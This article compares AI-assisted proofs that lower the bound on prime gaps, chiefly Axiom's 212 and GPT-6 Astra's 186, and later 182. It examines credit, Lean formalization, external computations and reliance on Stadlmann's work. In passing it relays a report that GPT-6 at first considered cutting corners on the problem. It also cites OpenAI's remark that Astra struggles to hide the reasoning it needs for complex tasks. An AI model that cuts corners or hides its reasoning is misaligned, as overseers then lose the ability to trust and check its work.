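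The proof must also replace the step function with smooth functions and group nearby primes into narrow bands. Both changes can be made arbitrarily small before x goes to infinity, so they fit within the margin.

### The 40-element set

OpenAI applies DHL[40,2] to a set of 40 even numbers, sorted here by last digit.

| Last digit | Elements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 20, 30, 50, 60, 90, 110, 120, 140, 170, 180 |
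| 2 | 2, 12, 32, 42, 72, 92, 102, 132, 152, 162, 182 |
| 6 | 6, 26, 36, 56, 86, 116, 126, 146, 156, 176, 186 |
| 8 | 48, 68, 78, 98, 138, 158, 168 |

For each of the twelve primes that need testing, the set misses at least one remainder.

| Prime | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing remainder | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

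For example, the only even numbers up to 186 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 37 are 40 and 114, and neither is in the set. The set has diameter 186, so H1 ≤ 186.

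## What the AI systems did and what the machine checks cover

Each company's result took four kinds of work: finding the argument, running the computations, writing the paper and translating the proof into Lean. Axiom states fairly clearly which part its AI system did. OpenAI credits its model with the proof but says little about the rest.

| | Bound of 212 | Bound of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the argument | Nine named authors | GPT-6 Astra |
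| Computations | The authors, on a computing cluster | A Python program of unstated authorship |
| Writing the paper | The authors, with two people helping on the draft | Not stated |
| Lean proof | AxiomProver | Not stated |

### GPT-6 Astra and the proof of 186

OpenAI ends the abstract of its paper with the sentence "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra" and names no human author. In the launch announcement, OpenAI writes more modestly that Astra "helped establish" the bound. The abstract deserves more weight because it is a deliberate statement of credit, while the announcement has only a short footnote for general readers. But the abstract credits Astra only with the proof and doesn't state who chose the problem, checked the argument or edited the text.

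Neither the paper nor the announcement describes the prompts or any hints from mathematicians, or gives the number of attempts, the running time or the cost. The prompts matter here because Polymath suggested in 2014 that densely divisible moduli could enlarge the support. The model had much less to discover if somebody pointed it to that suggestion than if it was only asked for a bound below 246.

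新智元 quotes Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher who helped test the model, as saying he watched it lower the bound from 246 to 186. This may mean that the work started from Polymath's bound rather than Stadlmann's 240, but a celebratory launch-day post is weak evidence of what the prompt contained.

OpenAI released an abridged record of the model's reasoning. According to the subheading of 新智元's article, GPT-6 at first considered cutting corners, a claim presumably based on such a record. The article links to the record for the long-gaps theorem, so the anecdote may not concern the bound of 186.

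An abridged record is limited because somebody decided what to leave out, and even a full one might be incomplete. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor and has more control over what it writes down on simpler tasks. But the company says Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and producing a proof this long is surely a complex task.

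OpenAI disclosed only slightly more in October, when it released 372 mathematical results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of them came with prompts, and the same ten came with a compressed summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI called these summaries reasoning traces, a name that Leech and colleagues consider spurious. OpenAI also gave an average computing time of about three hours per result, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000.

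Those figures are not a reliable estimate of the cost of the proof of 186. Leech and colleagues contrast the October runs with earlier work by swarms of 10,000 agents, and OpenAI has not said which kind of run produced the prime gaps result. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results, a success rate of 9 per cent, but that rate does not show how often Astra failed on prime gaps before it succeeded.

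### Who found the improvements behind 212

Axiom's paper does not support the claim that AxiomProver cut the bound to 212, which 新智元 reported as an announcement by the company. Charton and colleagues write that "we optimized Stadlmann's methodology" after extensive numerical experiments on a distributed computing cluster, and they thank a colleague, Shubho Sengupta, for setting up the machines. They mention AxiomProver in a short appendix, crediting it only with the Lean certificate.

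The omission is informative because Axiom Math credits its system with new mathematics elsewhere. One entry in its *Selected publications* concerns the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting values reach 1 quickly. According to the entry, AxiomProver was asked to formalize and improve this work and "autonomously developed the refinement". The paper nevertheless appeared under the name of Kenny Lau, who also co-wrote the paper on 212 with eight others. For most other recent results, Axiom Math says only that AxiomProver formalized them.

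So the nine authors, not AxiomProver, most likely found the improvements that led to 212, though they may have used AI tools to write code or to steer the search for parameters. The paper does not describe the search software.

AxiomProver is usually used for formal proof. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes it as an autonomous system of several AI agents that work together to prove theorems in Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and that it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof. People write the accompanying articles.

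On the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the contest and the other 4 over the next few days. It took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) to produce a 652-line proof for problem A1. Charton and colleagues give no comparable figures for the certificate of 212. They say that AxiomProver generated it autonomously from "natural-language specifications", but they don't say who wrote the specifications or how detailed they were.

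### The earlier Lean proof of 246

Axiom's work on the older bound gives a better idea of how much people contribute to such a formalization. In August 2026 the company produced a Lean proof of Polymath's bound of 246. Aanegola and colleagues list 42 contributors on the project's web page. Eight worked on the mathematics and 34 on the engineering, including two who did both, and two others were principal investigators.

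The work began with a blueprint, a version of the proof written for translation into Lean. It is about 150 pages long. Each definition introduces one object, and each lemma has one conclusion and a list of everything it uses. No entry may refer to a later one. The blueprint spells out even textbook facts that a number theorist would use without comment in a research paper, such as that the sum of μ(t) over all divisors t of a number s is 1 if s = 1 and 0 otherwise.

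AxiomProver then wrote the Lean code. The team reviewed it and used the company's own tools to organise it into a library called PrimeGapsLib. The library builds on Mathlib, the main collection of mathematics in Lean, and on a project by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao around the prime number theorem.

Chen and colleagues assume only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. They prove by exact computation that the variational ratio exceeds 4.0043 for k = 50.

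Eight of the nine people who wrote the paper on 212 had worked on this project, and they thank all 34 other contributors in the acknowledgements. They do not say whether AxiomProver reused the library. It probably did, because the library already contained the step from a weighted average above 1 to infinitely many close pairs of primes, and the expansion of the squared weight into moduli. Evaluating the sieve sums would have needed more work, because the support for 212 is more complicated than Polymath's. A recent library of this kind helps explain how Axiom could have a Lean certificate within about three days of Stadlmann's preprint.

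### What the Lean files take as given

A team can use a published theorem in a Lean proof without translating the theorem's own proof into Lean, by making the theorem a hypothesis. Lean then checks the reasoning from that hypothesis as strictly as it would check a proof without one. Axiom Math does this routinely, and several of its results from September 2026 come with Lean proofs that assume theorems from the existing literature.

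| Bound | Hypotheses in the Lean proof | Check of the numerical inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 246 | The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem | Inside Lean |
| 212 | Five equidistribution estimates; a version of Bombieri–Vinogradov; the decomposition of the primes; a variational ratio above 4 | Separate, in exact arithmetic |
| 186 | Two bounds on exponential sums; numerical bounds on the integrals | Separate, with a Python program |

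For the bound of 212, the version of Bombieri–Vinogradov concerns products of two factors instead of primes, because the proof has already broken the primes into such pieces. The Lean proof assumes that decomposition too, and deduces the bound from these facts. The appendix does not list the packing of rough factors into bins as a hypothesis, so the Lean proof should cover all 455 cases of it. That would be useful, since the paper reports only that every case succeeded.

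The certificate does not cover the equidistribution estimates, so anyone who wants to check them has to read that part of the argument. These estimates are among the newest parts. Stadlmann had relaxed the older ones in a preprint that was then three days old.

OpenAI's Lean file proves DHL[40,2], after which only the 40-element set is needed to reach 186. OpenAI lists only two kinds of hypotheses, numerical bounds and estimates for exponential sums over finite fields. The list doesn't include Bombieri–Vinogradov or any other equidistribution estimate. If it is complete, the file proves every equidistribution estimate it uses, including Stadlmann's in the version for triply densely divisible moduli. OpenAI's Lean proof would then cover far more of the number theory than Axiom's does.

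OpenAI's first hypothesis is an exponential-sum estimate. It concerns a prime p, a number c that p does not divide, and all triples of remainders x, y and z modulo p with xyz = c modulo p. Each triple gives the point on the unit circle at an angle of (x + y + z)/p of a full turn. The hypothesis is that the sum of these points has absolute value at most 3p. For p = 101 there are 10,000 triples, because x and y can each be any of the 100 non-zero remainders and together determine z. The sum would have absolute value 10,000 if all the points coincided, but the hypothesis limits it to 303.

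The other hypothesis concerns Kloosterman sums, which are similar sums over pairs with a fixed product. Each has size at most 2√p. The proof requires a bound for a sum of p − 2 products of two Kloosterman sums, and the hypothesis is that the total is at most 8p√p. For p = 101, bounding the 99 products separately gives about 40,000, while the hypothesis gives about 8,100.

Both estimates go back to Deligne's work on the Riemann hypothesis over finite fields, and number theorists have relied on them for decades. Formalizing that work would be a large project in algebraic geometry, so leaving it out made sense.

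Neither Lean proof seems to have appeared in a version without these hypotheses by early December 2026. The Lean proof for the later bound of 182 also assumes numerical and finite-field bounds.

### The computations outside Lean

Both companies checked the decisive numerical inequality with ordinary software. In the proof of 212, Charton and colleagues compute the ratio in exact fractions and write that this verification is "presently performed separately". "Presently" suggests they meant to bring it into Lean, as the company had done for 246. The calculation is harder for 212 because the region of integration splits into many more pieces.

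For 186, OpenAI supplies a program that uses Python-FLINT, a library for number-theoretic and high-precision computation. A companion document contains the coefficient tables, algorithms and verification records. The program computes with intervals. If a number is known only to lie between 1.414 and 1.415, the program records its square as lying between 1.999 and 2.003. Rounding can widen the intervals, but they still contain the true values, so a final lower bound above 1 is rigorous. The intervals must be narrow because the final margin is only about 1 part in 50,000.

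Accepting this computation requires trusting more software than accepting a Lean proof does. A Lean proof is checked by a small program, while the interval bounds depend on the whole FLINT library and on OpenAI's own code, where a misplaced limit of integration would go unnoticed.

The program must bound exactly the quantities that appear in the Lean hypotheses, but the companion document scales them differently. OpenAI explains that every integral and every loss in that document differs from the paper's by the same positive factor, so the ratios are unchanged. The explanation is easy to follow, but Lean does not check it, because the change of scale happens outside the Lean file.

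Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to confirm that the statement has the same meaning as the one in the paper. If a file defined "admissible" wrongly, for example, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. OpenAI acknowledged in its repository notes that there had been "No independent human semantic review". DHL[40,2] takes only a few lines to state, so a specialist could check the conclusion quickly. The numerical hypotheses would take longer because they involve the detailed shape of the support. Leech and colleagues describe the same gap in October's release, where 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

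According to the notes, OpenAI also had not established how often the word "sorry" occurs in the whole file. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. This is probably not a serious problem, because Lean normally prints a warning wherever a proof uses the word, and OpenAI reported that its build had finished without errors or warnings.

### A proof of ten million characters

OpenAI's Lean proof takes up about 10 megabytes, or more than 3,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. In an online discussion on the day of the launch, one commenter called such a result worthless, saying that nobody could read the file and that most of it might be padding. Another compared it to the 500 pages in which Paolo Ruffini argued in 1799 that no general formula solves equations of degree five. Évariste Galois later explained the same fact in far fewer pages, using ideas that changed algebra.

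AxiomProver wrote most of Axiom's library, though people planned and organised it, and the library proves a bound of 246, not 212. For both reasons it is a poor comparison for OpenAI's file, which somebody had defended as not that unusual because Axiom's "human-written" library was 4 megabytes long. Axiom's paper does not give the size of the certificate for 212.

The proof's length is little reason to doubt its correctness. Lean checks the steps that lead to the conclusion, and unused material has no effect on them, so padding cannot make a false theorem pass. A bug in Lean could let an error through in a file of any length.

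Both companies also explained their proofs in papers of ordinary length, which addresses the fairer complaint that the Lean file teaches nothing. The paper for the bound of 212 is about 46 pages long, and the main text and analytic appendix of the paper for 186 are together slightly shorter. The central new idea in OpenAI's paper, splitting the cube of each prime between two divisors, takes about half a page, including its proof. A number theorist can read it, see why it works and use it elsewhere without opening the Lean file.

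Some of the argument for 186 is still hard to learn from in any format. OpenAI bounds the loss from cutting F back to the true support by covering the failures with 61 intervals of one kind, 30 of another and six further terms, each with its own numerical estimate. These estimates establish that k = 40 works, but readers can learn little from them about why the proof could reach 40 and not yet 39.

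Formalization can also reveal errors in published proofs. In October, Axiom Math reported that its engineers had found counterexamples to an assertion in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem while translating the proof into Lean. The theorem is part of the classification of finite simple groups. Other proofs of it remained valid, and the company's mathematicians wrote a new one.

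## How much each result owes to Stadlmann

OpenAI's paper cites Stadlmann's 2025 paper. On the day of the launch, some readers took this as a sign that the bound of 186 built on her 2026 preprint. Both companies used theorems she had already published, but they differ on whether they used the preprint's method and whether they started work because of it.

| | Axiom's bound of 212 | OpenAI's bound of 186 |
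|---|---|---|
| Uses theorems from the 2025 paper | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the method of the 2026 preprint | Yes, with full credit | Nothing in the proof suggests it |
| Began because of the preprint | Almost certainly | Not because of its publication, but earlier news of it could have played a part |

### Axiom's debt to the preprint

Charton and colleagues write that the support, the relaxed equidistribution estimates and the way of splitting moduli "all originate in her work". They call the region in their formal definition the "Stadlmann support". An appendix breaks their proof into nine parts and gives the source of each, citing the 2026 preprint for all nine.

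| Part of the proof of 212 | Place in Stadlmann's preprint | Earlier work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sieve criterion | Proposition 1 | Polymath |
| Breaking the primes into pieces | Proposition 2 | None listed |
| Type I estimate | Lemma 5 | Baker and Irving |
| Type IIa and IIb estimates | Lemmas 3 and 4 | Polymath |
| Type IIc estimate | Lemma 6 | Stadlmann's 2025 paper |
| Type III estimate | Lemma 7 | Polymath |
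| Splitting the moduli | Lemmas 11 to 13 | None listed |
| Moduli near x^(1/2) | Proof of Lemma 6 | Polymath |
| Function F and its ratio | Section 6 | Polymath |

The appendix also describes what Charton and colleagues changed in each part, but it slightly understates how much they took from Stadlmann. For example, it lists the switch from multiple dense divisibility to specific divisors among their changes for Types IIa and IIb, although the introduction correctly credits that switch to Stadlmann. Charton and colleagues' own contribution is in the last three rows of the table and in the choice of parameters.

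They also carry over parts of the preprint that they do not need. They state the sieve criterion for a general prime minorant, including Stadlmann's penalty for the dropped square, and then set both the minorant's loss and the penalty to zero. They keep her value of 0.38 for the boundary of the Type I range, too.

The proof of 212 also depends on the 2025 paper, through the Type IIc estimate. Without it, Charton and colleagues would have to handle products with a factor near x^0.4 using the relaxed version of Polymath's estimate, which requires 24ω + 7δ < 0.2. For moduli up to x^0.514, ω is 0.007, so δ would have to be below 0.0046 instead of the 0.0164 they use. With δ at 0.0164, they could only use moduli up to about x^0.507, barely further than in the proof of 240.

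Axiom was interested in prime gaps before the preprint appeared, since it had just formalised the bound of 246, but the team could not have started optimising Stadlmann's method before knowing what it was. The team may have known something about it before 31 August. In the preprint, Stadlmann thanks Jesse Thorner, one of the nine people who wrote the paper on 212, for support and helpful conversations during the project. She does not say when they talked or what about, and there is no evidence that Axiom had her text or code early. Still, the conversations make it less certain that the team did all its work in the three days after publication.

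Terence Tao's timeline of these events, quoted on the investor eChai Ventures' web page *The Navier-Stokes Week*, describes the preprint as developing an equidistribution theorem. This describes its value to Axiom well, because the preprint's general theorems made the bound of 212 possible. Its own bound of 240 was out of date within days.

### OpenAI's debt to the 2025 paper

OpenAI takes two things from the 2025 paper, an equidistribution estimate and the prime minorant. The estimate is bilinear, which means that it applies to products of two factors with nearly arbitrary weights. In Stadlmann's version, the smaller factor is between x^(1/2 − σ) and x^(1/2), and the parameters have to satisfy

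- 72ω + 24δ < 1,
- 48ω + 16δ + 4σ < 1,
- 64ω + 20δ + 2σ < 1.

OpenAI's version has the same three conditions. For the primes, σ must be just above 1/10, so the second condition becomes 240ω + 80δ < 3.

OpenAI's contribution here is to extend the estimate from smooth moduli to triply densely divisible ones, which Stadlmann had said was possible. Her proof repeatedly divides a modulus by one of its factors. This keeps a smooth number smooth, but a Y-densely divisible number divided by d may be only Yd-densely divisible, so OpenAI has to track the loss at each step. Otherwise OpenAI's proof follows hers lemma by lemma and keeps many of her auxiliary choices. Both proofs, for instance, use a divisor of size about N/(x^(50ε)H²), where N is the size of the smaller factor, H is the length of another sum and ε is tiny. The 50 is just a convenient number, so its reappearance is a clear sign that the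 argument comes from Stadlmann's paper.

The extension matters as much as the original estimate, because at the top of OpenAI's range smooth moduli could have only tiny prime factors.

Comparing the moduli used in the proof of 186 with the available levels of distribution shows whether the proof needs Stadlmann's results. The main term in the count of primes has moduli up to x^0.5242, and the correction to that term has moduli up to x^0.5253.

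| Result | Level of distribution | Covers the main term? | Covers the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath, doubly densely divisible moduli | 0.5214 | No | No |
| Polymath, smooth moduli | 0.5233 | No | No |
| Stadlmann, primes | 0.5250 | Yes | No |
| Stadlmann, minorant | 0.5253 | Yes | Yes |

The proof as written fails without Stadlmann's work, because Polymath's levels are too low for the main term and only her minorant reaches far enough for the correction.

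A rough calculation suggests how much of the improvement this accounts for. Shrinking every cutoff in the proof by the same percentage lowers the variational ratio by that percentage. Reducing the largest moduli from x^0.5253 to x^0.5233 would therefore lower the ratio by about 0.4 per cent, and reducing them to x^0.5214 would lower it by about 0.7 per cent. Either reduction far exceeds the margin at k = 40, which is about 0.002 per cent. But Polymath's upper limit for the ratio on the ordinary simplex rises by about 0.6 per cent with each additional element of the tuple. If the ratio on OpenAI's support rises at a similar rate, the same construction with Polymath's estimates alone would reach k = 41 or 42. The narrowest admissible tuples of those sizes have diameters 188 and 196.

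This is only an estimate, because the conditions on large primes would also change. It suggests that Stadlmann's theorems are essential for the exact bound of 186 but account for a fairly small part of the drop from 246. The larger support probably accounts for most of the drop.

### Corrections to the 2025 paper

In three footnotes, OpenAI corrects or clarifies details of Stadlmann's argument for the minorant. (A further footnote corrects a step in a paper by Baker and Irving.) If αi is the exponent of the ith prime, so that the prime is x^αi, the main points are these:

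- **An impossible condition.** One lemma requires α4 to be smaller than α3 and also at least as large as α3, so no primes qualify. OpenAI removes the first requirement. The region that remains is the one Stadlmann uses later in her own proof, so this is probably a misprint.
- **The sum of the exponents.** For a number n between x and 2x, the exponents of its prime factors add up to log n / log x, which can be slightly more than 1. For x = 10^100 the excess is at most 0.003. OpenAI uses the exact sum and shows that another estimate covers the few products this affects.
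- **Equal primes.** One step replaces the indicator of the primes by a sum over numbers without small prime factors and then subtracts the products of two primes. OpenAI points out that the two primes may be equal.
- **A missing check.** Stadlmann applies a lemma of Baker and Irving in which one sequence must be evenly spread over small moduli. This is known as the Siegel–Walfisz property. OpenAI proves that the sequences in question have it. Stadlmann states the requirement explicitly in a neighbouring proof.

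These repairs are small and leave the minorant unchanged. The footnotes are good evidence that OpenAI relied heavily on the 2025 paper, since it had no reason to repair these steps unless its own proof needed them. OpenAI cites the version Stadlmann posted in February 2025, so this material had been public for about 18 months.

### The supports side by side

The table compares the supports of the three new proofs with Polymath's. Sizes are exponents of x.

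| | Polymath | Stadlmann | Charton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 246 | 240 | 212 | 186 |
| k | 50 | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| Outer cutoff | 0.26 | 0.2605 | 0.265 | 0.2743 |
| Inner cutoff, for counting primes | 0.24 | 0.2455 | 0.249 | 0.2499 (0.251 in the correction) |
| Largest modulus in the count of primes | 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 0.5242 (0.5253 in the correction) |
| Prime minorant | No | No | No | Only in the correction |
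| Largest prime in any divisor | No separate limit | 0.15 | 0.1554 | 0.19037 |
| What the extra conditions limit | – | Sum of the large divisors | Sum of the large divisors | Prime factors of the divisors |

All three new proofs start from Polymath's trick of dropping a square, and use Bombieri–Vinogradov up to about x^(1/2) and newer estimates beyond it. They all let small primes make up for large ones when a modulus has to be split. Each chooses its support so that every factor of an allowed divisor is also allowed. Apart from OpenAI's correction, only the product of the outer and inner sums has moduli beyond x^(1/2). The moduli in the square of the inner sum stay just below that, at x^0.491, x^0.498 and x^0.4998.

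These similarities are weak evidence that OpenAI borrowed from the preprint. Both the dropped square and the suggestion of using densely divisible moduli to enlarge the support come from Polymath. Anyone who started from the 2014 papers and tried to improve the bound of 246 could have arrived at the same outline.

To solve the central problem, Stadlmann relaxed the conditions of the equidistribution estimates until they covered her moduli, while OpenAI kept the dense divisibility requirement and looked for a support whose moduli satisfy it.

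As a result, neither support contains the other. Suppose the divisors in a list multiply to x^0.2 and one of them is a prime of size x^0.17. OpenAI's support includes this list, because the cap of x^0.19037 is the only condition on lists with a product below x^0.249. The supports for 240 and 212 exclude it. Now suppose the product is x^0.26, with one prime of size x^0.148 and the remaining primes all very small and spread over the other entries. Stadlmann's support for 240 includes this list, but OpenAI's excludes it, because at that size the conditions for moduli just above x^(1/2) keep every prime below x^0.144.

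OpenAI and Stadlmann also combine a minorant with the dropped square differently. In the preprint, Stadlmann's penalty applies to every n, even where the minorant is not negative. OpenAI bounds the square only where the minorant is negative, so the loss is much smaller. This would be a substantial improvement on the preprint if OpenAI had started from it, but the proof shows no trace of the preprint's version.

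### Was OpenAI's work independent?

OpenAI calls the proof of 240 "independent concurrent work". The proof of 186 supports this in that it does not seem to use the preprint's method. OpenAI cites individual lemmas from Polymath and from the 2025 paper throughout, but none from the preprint. Its proof has no counterpart to Stadlmann's limits on the sum of the large divisors and does not use her relaxed estimates. Anyone who had those estimates would have had reason to use them, because they require only a few specific divisors, whereas dense divisibility requires divisors near every size.

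The 30 August date on OpenAI's paper is little help in judging how much its result owes to Stadlmann, because the paper already gives her bound and the exact title of her preprint, which was not yet public on that date.

If OpenAI did know in advance, the different support does not show how much else it knew. Stadlmann's basic idea, to combine the support from Bombieri–Vinogradov with the one from newer estimates, can be stated in one sentence. A hint of that kind would be hard to detect in the finished proof, since Polymath published a similar suggestion. Even just knowing that somebody had beaten 246 would have been useful to OpenAI, because the bound had stood for twelve years and the news would have been a reason to spend a large amount of computing time on the problem.

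If the rumour of 22 August was about OpenAI, Stadlmann's preprint cannot have prompted OpenAI's work, because she posted it nine days later. An earlier leak is harder to rule out, since she had a first proof several months before, according to 梦晨's second-hand account. But nothing indicates that OpenAI knew of her proof when it chose the problem, and a well-known record with a simple numerical target is an obvious test for a new model.

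Neither OpenAI nor Stadlmann seems to have said publicly whether they were in contact. Stadlmann thanks four mathematicians in the preprint but does not mention OpenAI, and OpenAI's paper has no acknowledgements. The unpublished prompts and the full record of the model's reasoning, with dates, would be the best evidence of whether the model received any information about the preprint.

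## Bounds that others obtained afterwards

As of early December 2026, the lowest bound on H1 appears to be 182. It comes from *Prime gaps at most 182*, a set of manuscripts dated 4 September, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. They list Astra as the author and Romyar Sharifi, a mathematician at UCLA, as the person who prompted it.

Other people published weaker bounds in the same week. MathWorld lists proofs of 240 by Hanxin Zhang and 236 by Shiva Kintali. Song and Yue also proved 236. Weijie Su of OpenAI said that Anthropic had announced 188.

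| Date | Author | Bound | k | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Kintali | 236 | 48 | Several models helped develop the proof |
| 2 September | Hanxin Zhang | 240 | 49 | Proof credited to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 3 September | Anthropic, according to Su | 188 | 41 | Unknown |
| 4 September | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi | 182 | 39 | Proof credited to GPT-6 Astra |
| 4 September | Song and Yue | 236 | 48 | Not stated |

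Sharifi's manuscript states DHL[39,2] explicitly. The other values of k follow from the diameters of the narrowest admissible tuples:

| k | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 176 | 182 | 186 | 188 | 196 | 200 | 210 | 212 | 216 | 226 | 236 | 240 | 246 |

Nobody can improve these bounds by finding better tuples, because the diameters are already the smallest possible.

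### The proofs of 240 and 236

Lowering k from 49 to 48 reduces Polymath's upper limit for the variational ratio on the ordinary simplex by about 0.5 per cent, so a proof of 236 has to gain roughly that much over Stadlmann's. Axiom's step to k = 45 had to gain about 2 per cent. Stadlmann chose limits that are easy to check by hand, and a slightly better choice might well be enough for k = 48. If Song and Yue kept her method and changed only the parameters, their bound of 236 shows how much improvement the method gives without a large search.

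Their abstract traces the history of the problem only as far as Stadlmann's 240, so they probably finished the paper before they knew of the bounds of 212 or 186. They submitted it to a cryptography archive, which approved it on 9 September.

Kintali's paper is dated one day after Stadlmann's preprint. According to MathWorld, Kintali directed Claude, ChatGPT and two open-weight models in developing the proof, had OpenAI's Codex write the programs, and checked the work personally. The programs verify the finite calculations in exact arithmetic. The number theory comes from the existing literature, so the bound of 236 probably needed no new equidistribution estimate.

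Hanxin Zhang credits GPT-5.6 Sol, a model older than Astra, in a proof. A first version of the proof reportedly dates from 28 August, which would be three days before Stadlmann's preprint.

In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, 韩 (2026) interviewed Su about how OpenAI obtained its bounds. Su said he wanted to test an internal version of Astra on a problem he had known since primary school. On 15 August he used it to lower the bound from 246 to 240, and the bound then fell fairly quickly to 188. The last step, to 186, took the most work. By his account, OpenAI's first improvement came a week before the rumour on Mathstodon and 16 days before Stadlmann's preprint.

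So at least two AI models and a mathematician working without AI could take the first step past 246. The later steps were harder than the bounds suggest. Lowering k by eight took the bound from 240 to 188, and lowering it by one more took the bound to 186, but that last reduction was the slowest. It left the proof of 186 with a margin of only about 1 part in 50,000, which suggests that the construction was close to its limit.

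Su dates Anthropic's bound of 188 to 3 September, just after Axiom's announcement. Anthropic does not seem to have published a proof. OpenAI's intermediate bound was also 188, so a mix-up is possible, but Su mentions the two separately in the same answer. The 188 is more plausible than the 260 that 梦晨 reported.

### How the proof of 182 differs from the proof of 186

Sharifi's *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026) keeps most of the structure of OpenAI's argument. It splits the cube of each prime between two divisors in the same way, combines the primes with a minorant in a hybrid inequality, and computes on a simple region before cutting back to the true support. It also measures divisors against the same R = x^0.2624989.

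The main change is in the number theory. The proof of the bound of 182 uses published equidistribution estimates and two new ones, one for Type II products and one for Type III, which Astra proves in companion papers.

Suppose the shorter factor in a Type II product has size x^γ, and write the level as 1/2 + 2ω. The condition that matters most in the new estimate is

5γ > 3/2 + 40ω + 16δ.

A proof that handles the primes themselves must go down to γ = 0.4. As δ tends to 0, the condition then gives ω = 1/80, which corresponds to Stadlmann's level of 0.525, so the new estimate gains nothing there. At γ = 0.41361, however, it allows ω up to 0.0142, while Stadlmann's conditions allow only about 0.0129. Astra can use this gain only by replacing the primes with a minorant, which leaves out the products that would need a smaller γ.

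| | Proof of 186 | Proof of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest γ that the minorant needs | 0.40481 | 0.41361 |
| Level of distribution of the minorant | 0.5253 | About 0.5284 |
| Share of the primes' total that the minorant loses | At most 0.00002 | 0.000093 |
| Upper limit on any prime in a divisor | x^0.19037 | Below x^0.17277 |
| Cutoff of the larger approximation B′ | x^0.251 | x^0.2525 |

The new minorant is 1 on primes, −24 on products of five distinct primes in which any two multiply to less than x^0.41361, and 0 elsewhere. The 24 comes from two error terms in Harman's sieve, one of which counts each such product four times and the other twenty times. Some of the products in those error terms contain two primes whose product is above that limit. Astra adds these back because the Type II estimate covers them.

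The higher level increases the minorant loss, but the loss is still below one part in 10,000. It also requires a stricter limit on the primes in sieve divisors. If five primes multiply to about x and any two of them multiply to less than x^0.41361, then any four multiply to less than x^0.82722, so each prime is greater than x^0.17278. As in the proof of 186, the limit has to be below this lower bound.

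Astra also adds an intermediate region, in which the product of the divisors is at most x^0.2608. Pairing this region with B′ produces moduli up to about x^0.5133, for which estimates exist for both the primes and the minorant. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives the contribution of the five-prime products in this region. Presumably, fewer of these products then need the crude upper bound that OpenAI had to use for all of them.

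The proof fixes 726 rational coefficients for the function F. On the simple region the sieve exceeds its threshold by more than 0.000276, and restricting to the true support reduces this excess by at most 0.000212. The corrections therefore remove about 76 per cent of the excess, compared with almost 90 per cent in the proof of 186. Even so, k = 38 would need a substantial improvement.

With the parameters in the proof, the Type I, Type II and Type III conditions all fail near ω = 0.0142. Improving only one estimate would not raise the level of distribution unless the parameters changed too.

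The Lean proof also does not include a formal proof of one proposition from Fourier analysis. The two new estimates are the natural starting point for checking the result by hand.

### Clusters of three or more primes

The autumn's largest numerical gains were for clusters of more than two primes. In October, Lewulis proved that infinitely many groups of three primes span at most 31,140, down from 396,504 in Stadlmann's 2025 paper.

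| Primes in the cluster | Stadlmann, 2025 | Lewulis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 396,504 | 31,140 |
| 4 | 24,407,016 | 2,560,022 |
| 5 | 1,391,051,532 | 193,672,056 |
| 6 | 77,510,685,234 | 13,659,045,840 |

Lewulis uses no equidistribution estimate beyond Bombieri–Vinogradov. The gain comes from a better F. For three primes the ratio has to exceed 8 instead of 4, so k runs into the thousands, and high-degree polynomials in that many variables are hard to handle. Lewulis instead takes

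F = Q(1 + ε − t1 − … − tk) / ((1 + a·t1) · … · (1 + a·tk)),

where Q is a polynomial of degree at most 8 and a is close to k log k. Because the denominator is a product, a Laplace transform reduces the integrals over k variables to integrals over one. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested using the transform. The method gives k = 3,438 for three primes. On the ordinary simplex, Polymath's upper limit rules out anything below about 2,970.

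A later preprint by Kapila combines a larger support with OpenAI's methods and lowers the width for three primes by about another third, to 20,370. So the ideas behind the bound of 186 also work for larger clusters.

Lewulis had hoped that the new functions would help with pairs too. At k = 54 they raise the best known ratio on the ordinary simplex from 4.002 to 4.007, but at k = 53 they reach only 3.990, so 54 is still the smallest k that works there, as it was in 2014. Better functions alone can evidently do little more to improve the result for pairs, at least on the simplex.

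### How far the method can go

Lewulis's ratios can also be used to calculate how much a better level of distribution would help. On the ordinary simplex, a level θ is sufficient when θ/2 times the ratio exceeds 1.

| k | Best known ratio | Level that is sufficient | Bound on H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 4.007 | 0.5 | 270 |
| 50 | 3.937 | 0.508 | 246 |
| 20 | 3.128 | 0.640 | 80 |
| 10 | 2.545 | 0.786 | 32 |
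| 5 | 2.007 | 0.997 | 12 |

These levels would have to hold for all moduli, not only those that split well. Using larger supports lowers the required level somewhat, as the proofs of 186 and 182 show. But the best level for primes has risen only from about 0.502 to 0.525 since Zhang's proof in 2013, and a bound of 80 would need a much higher one.

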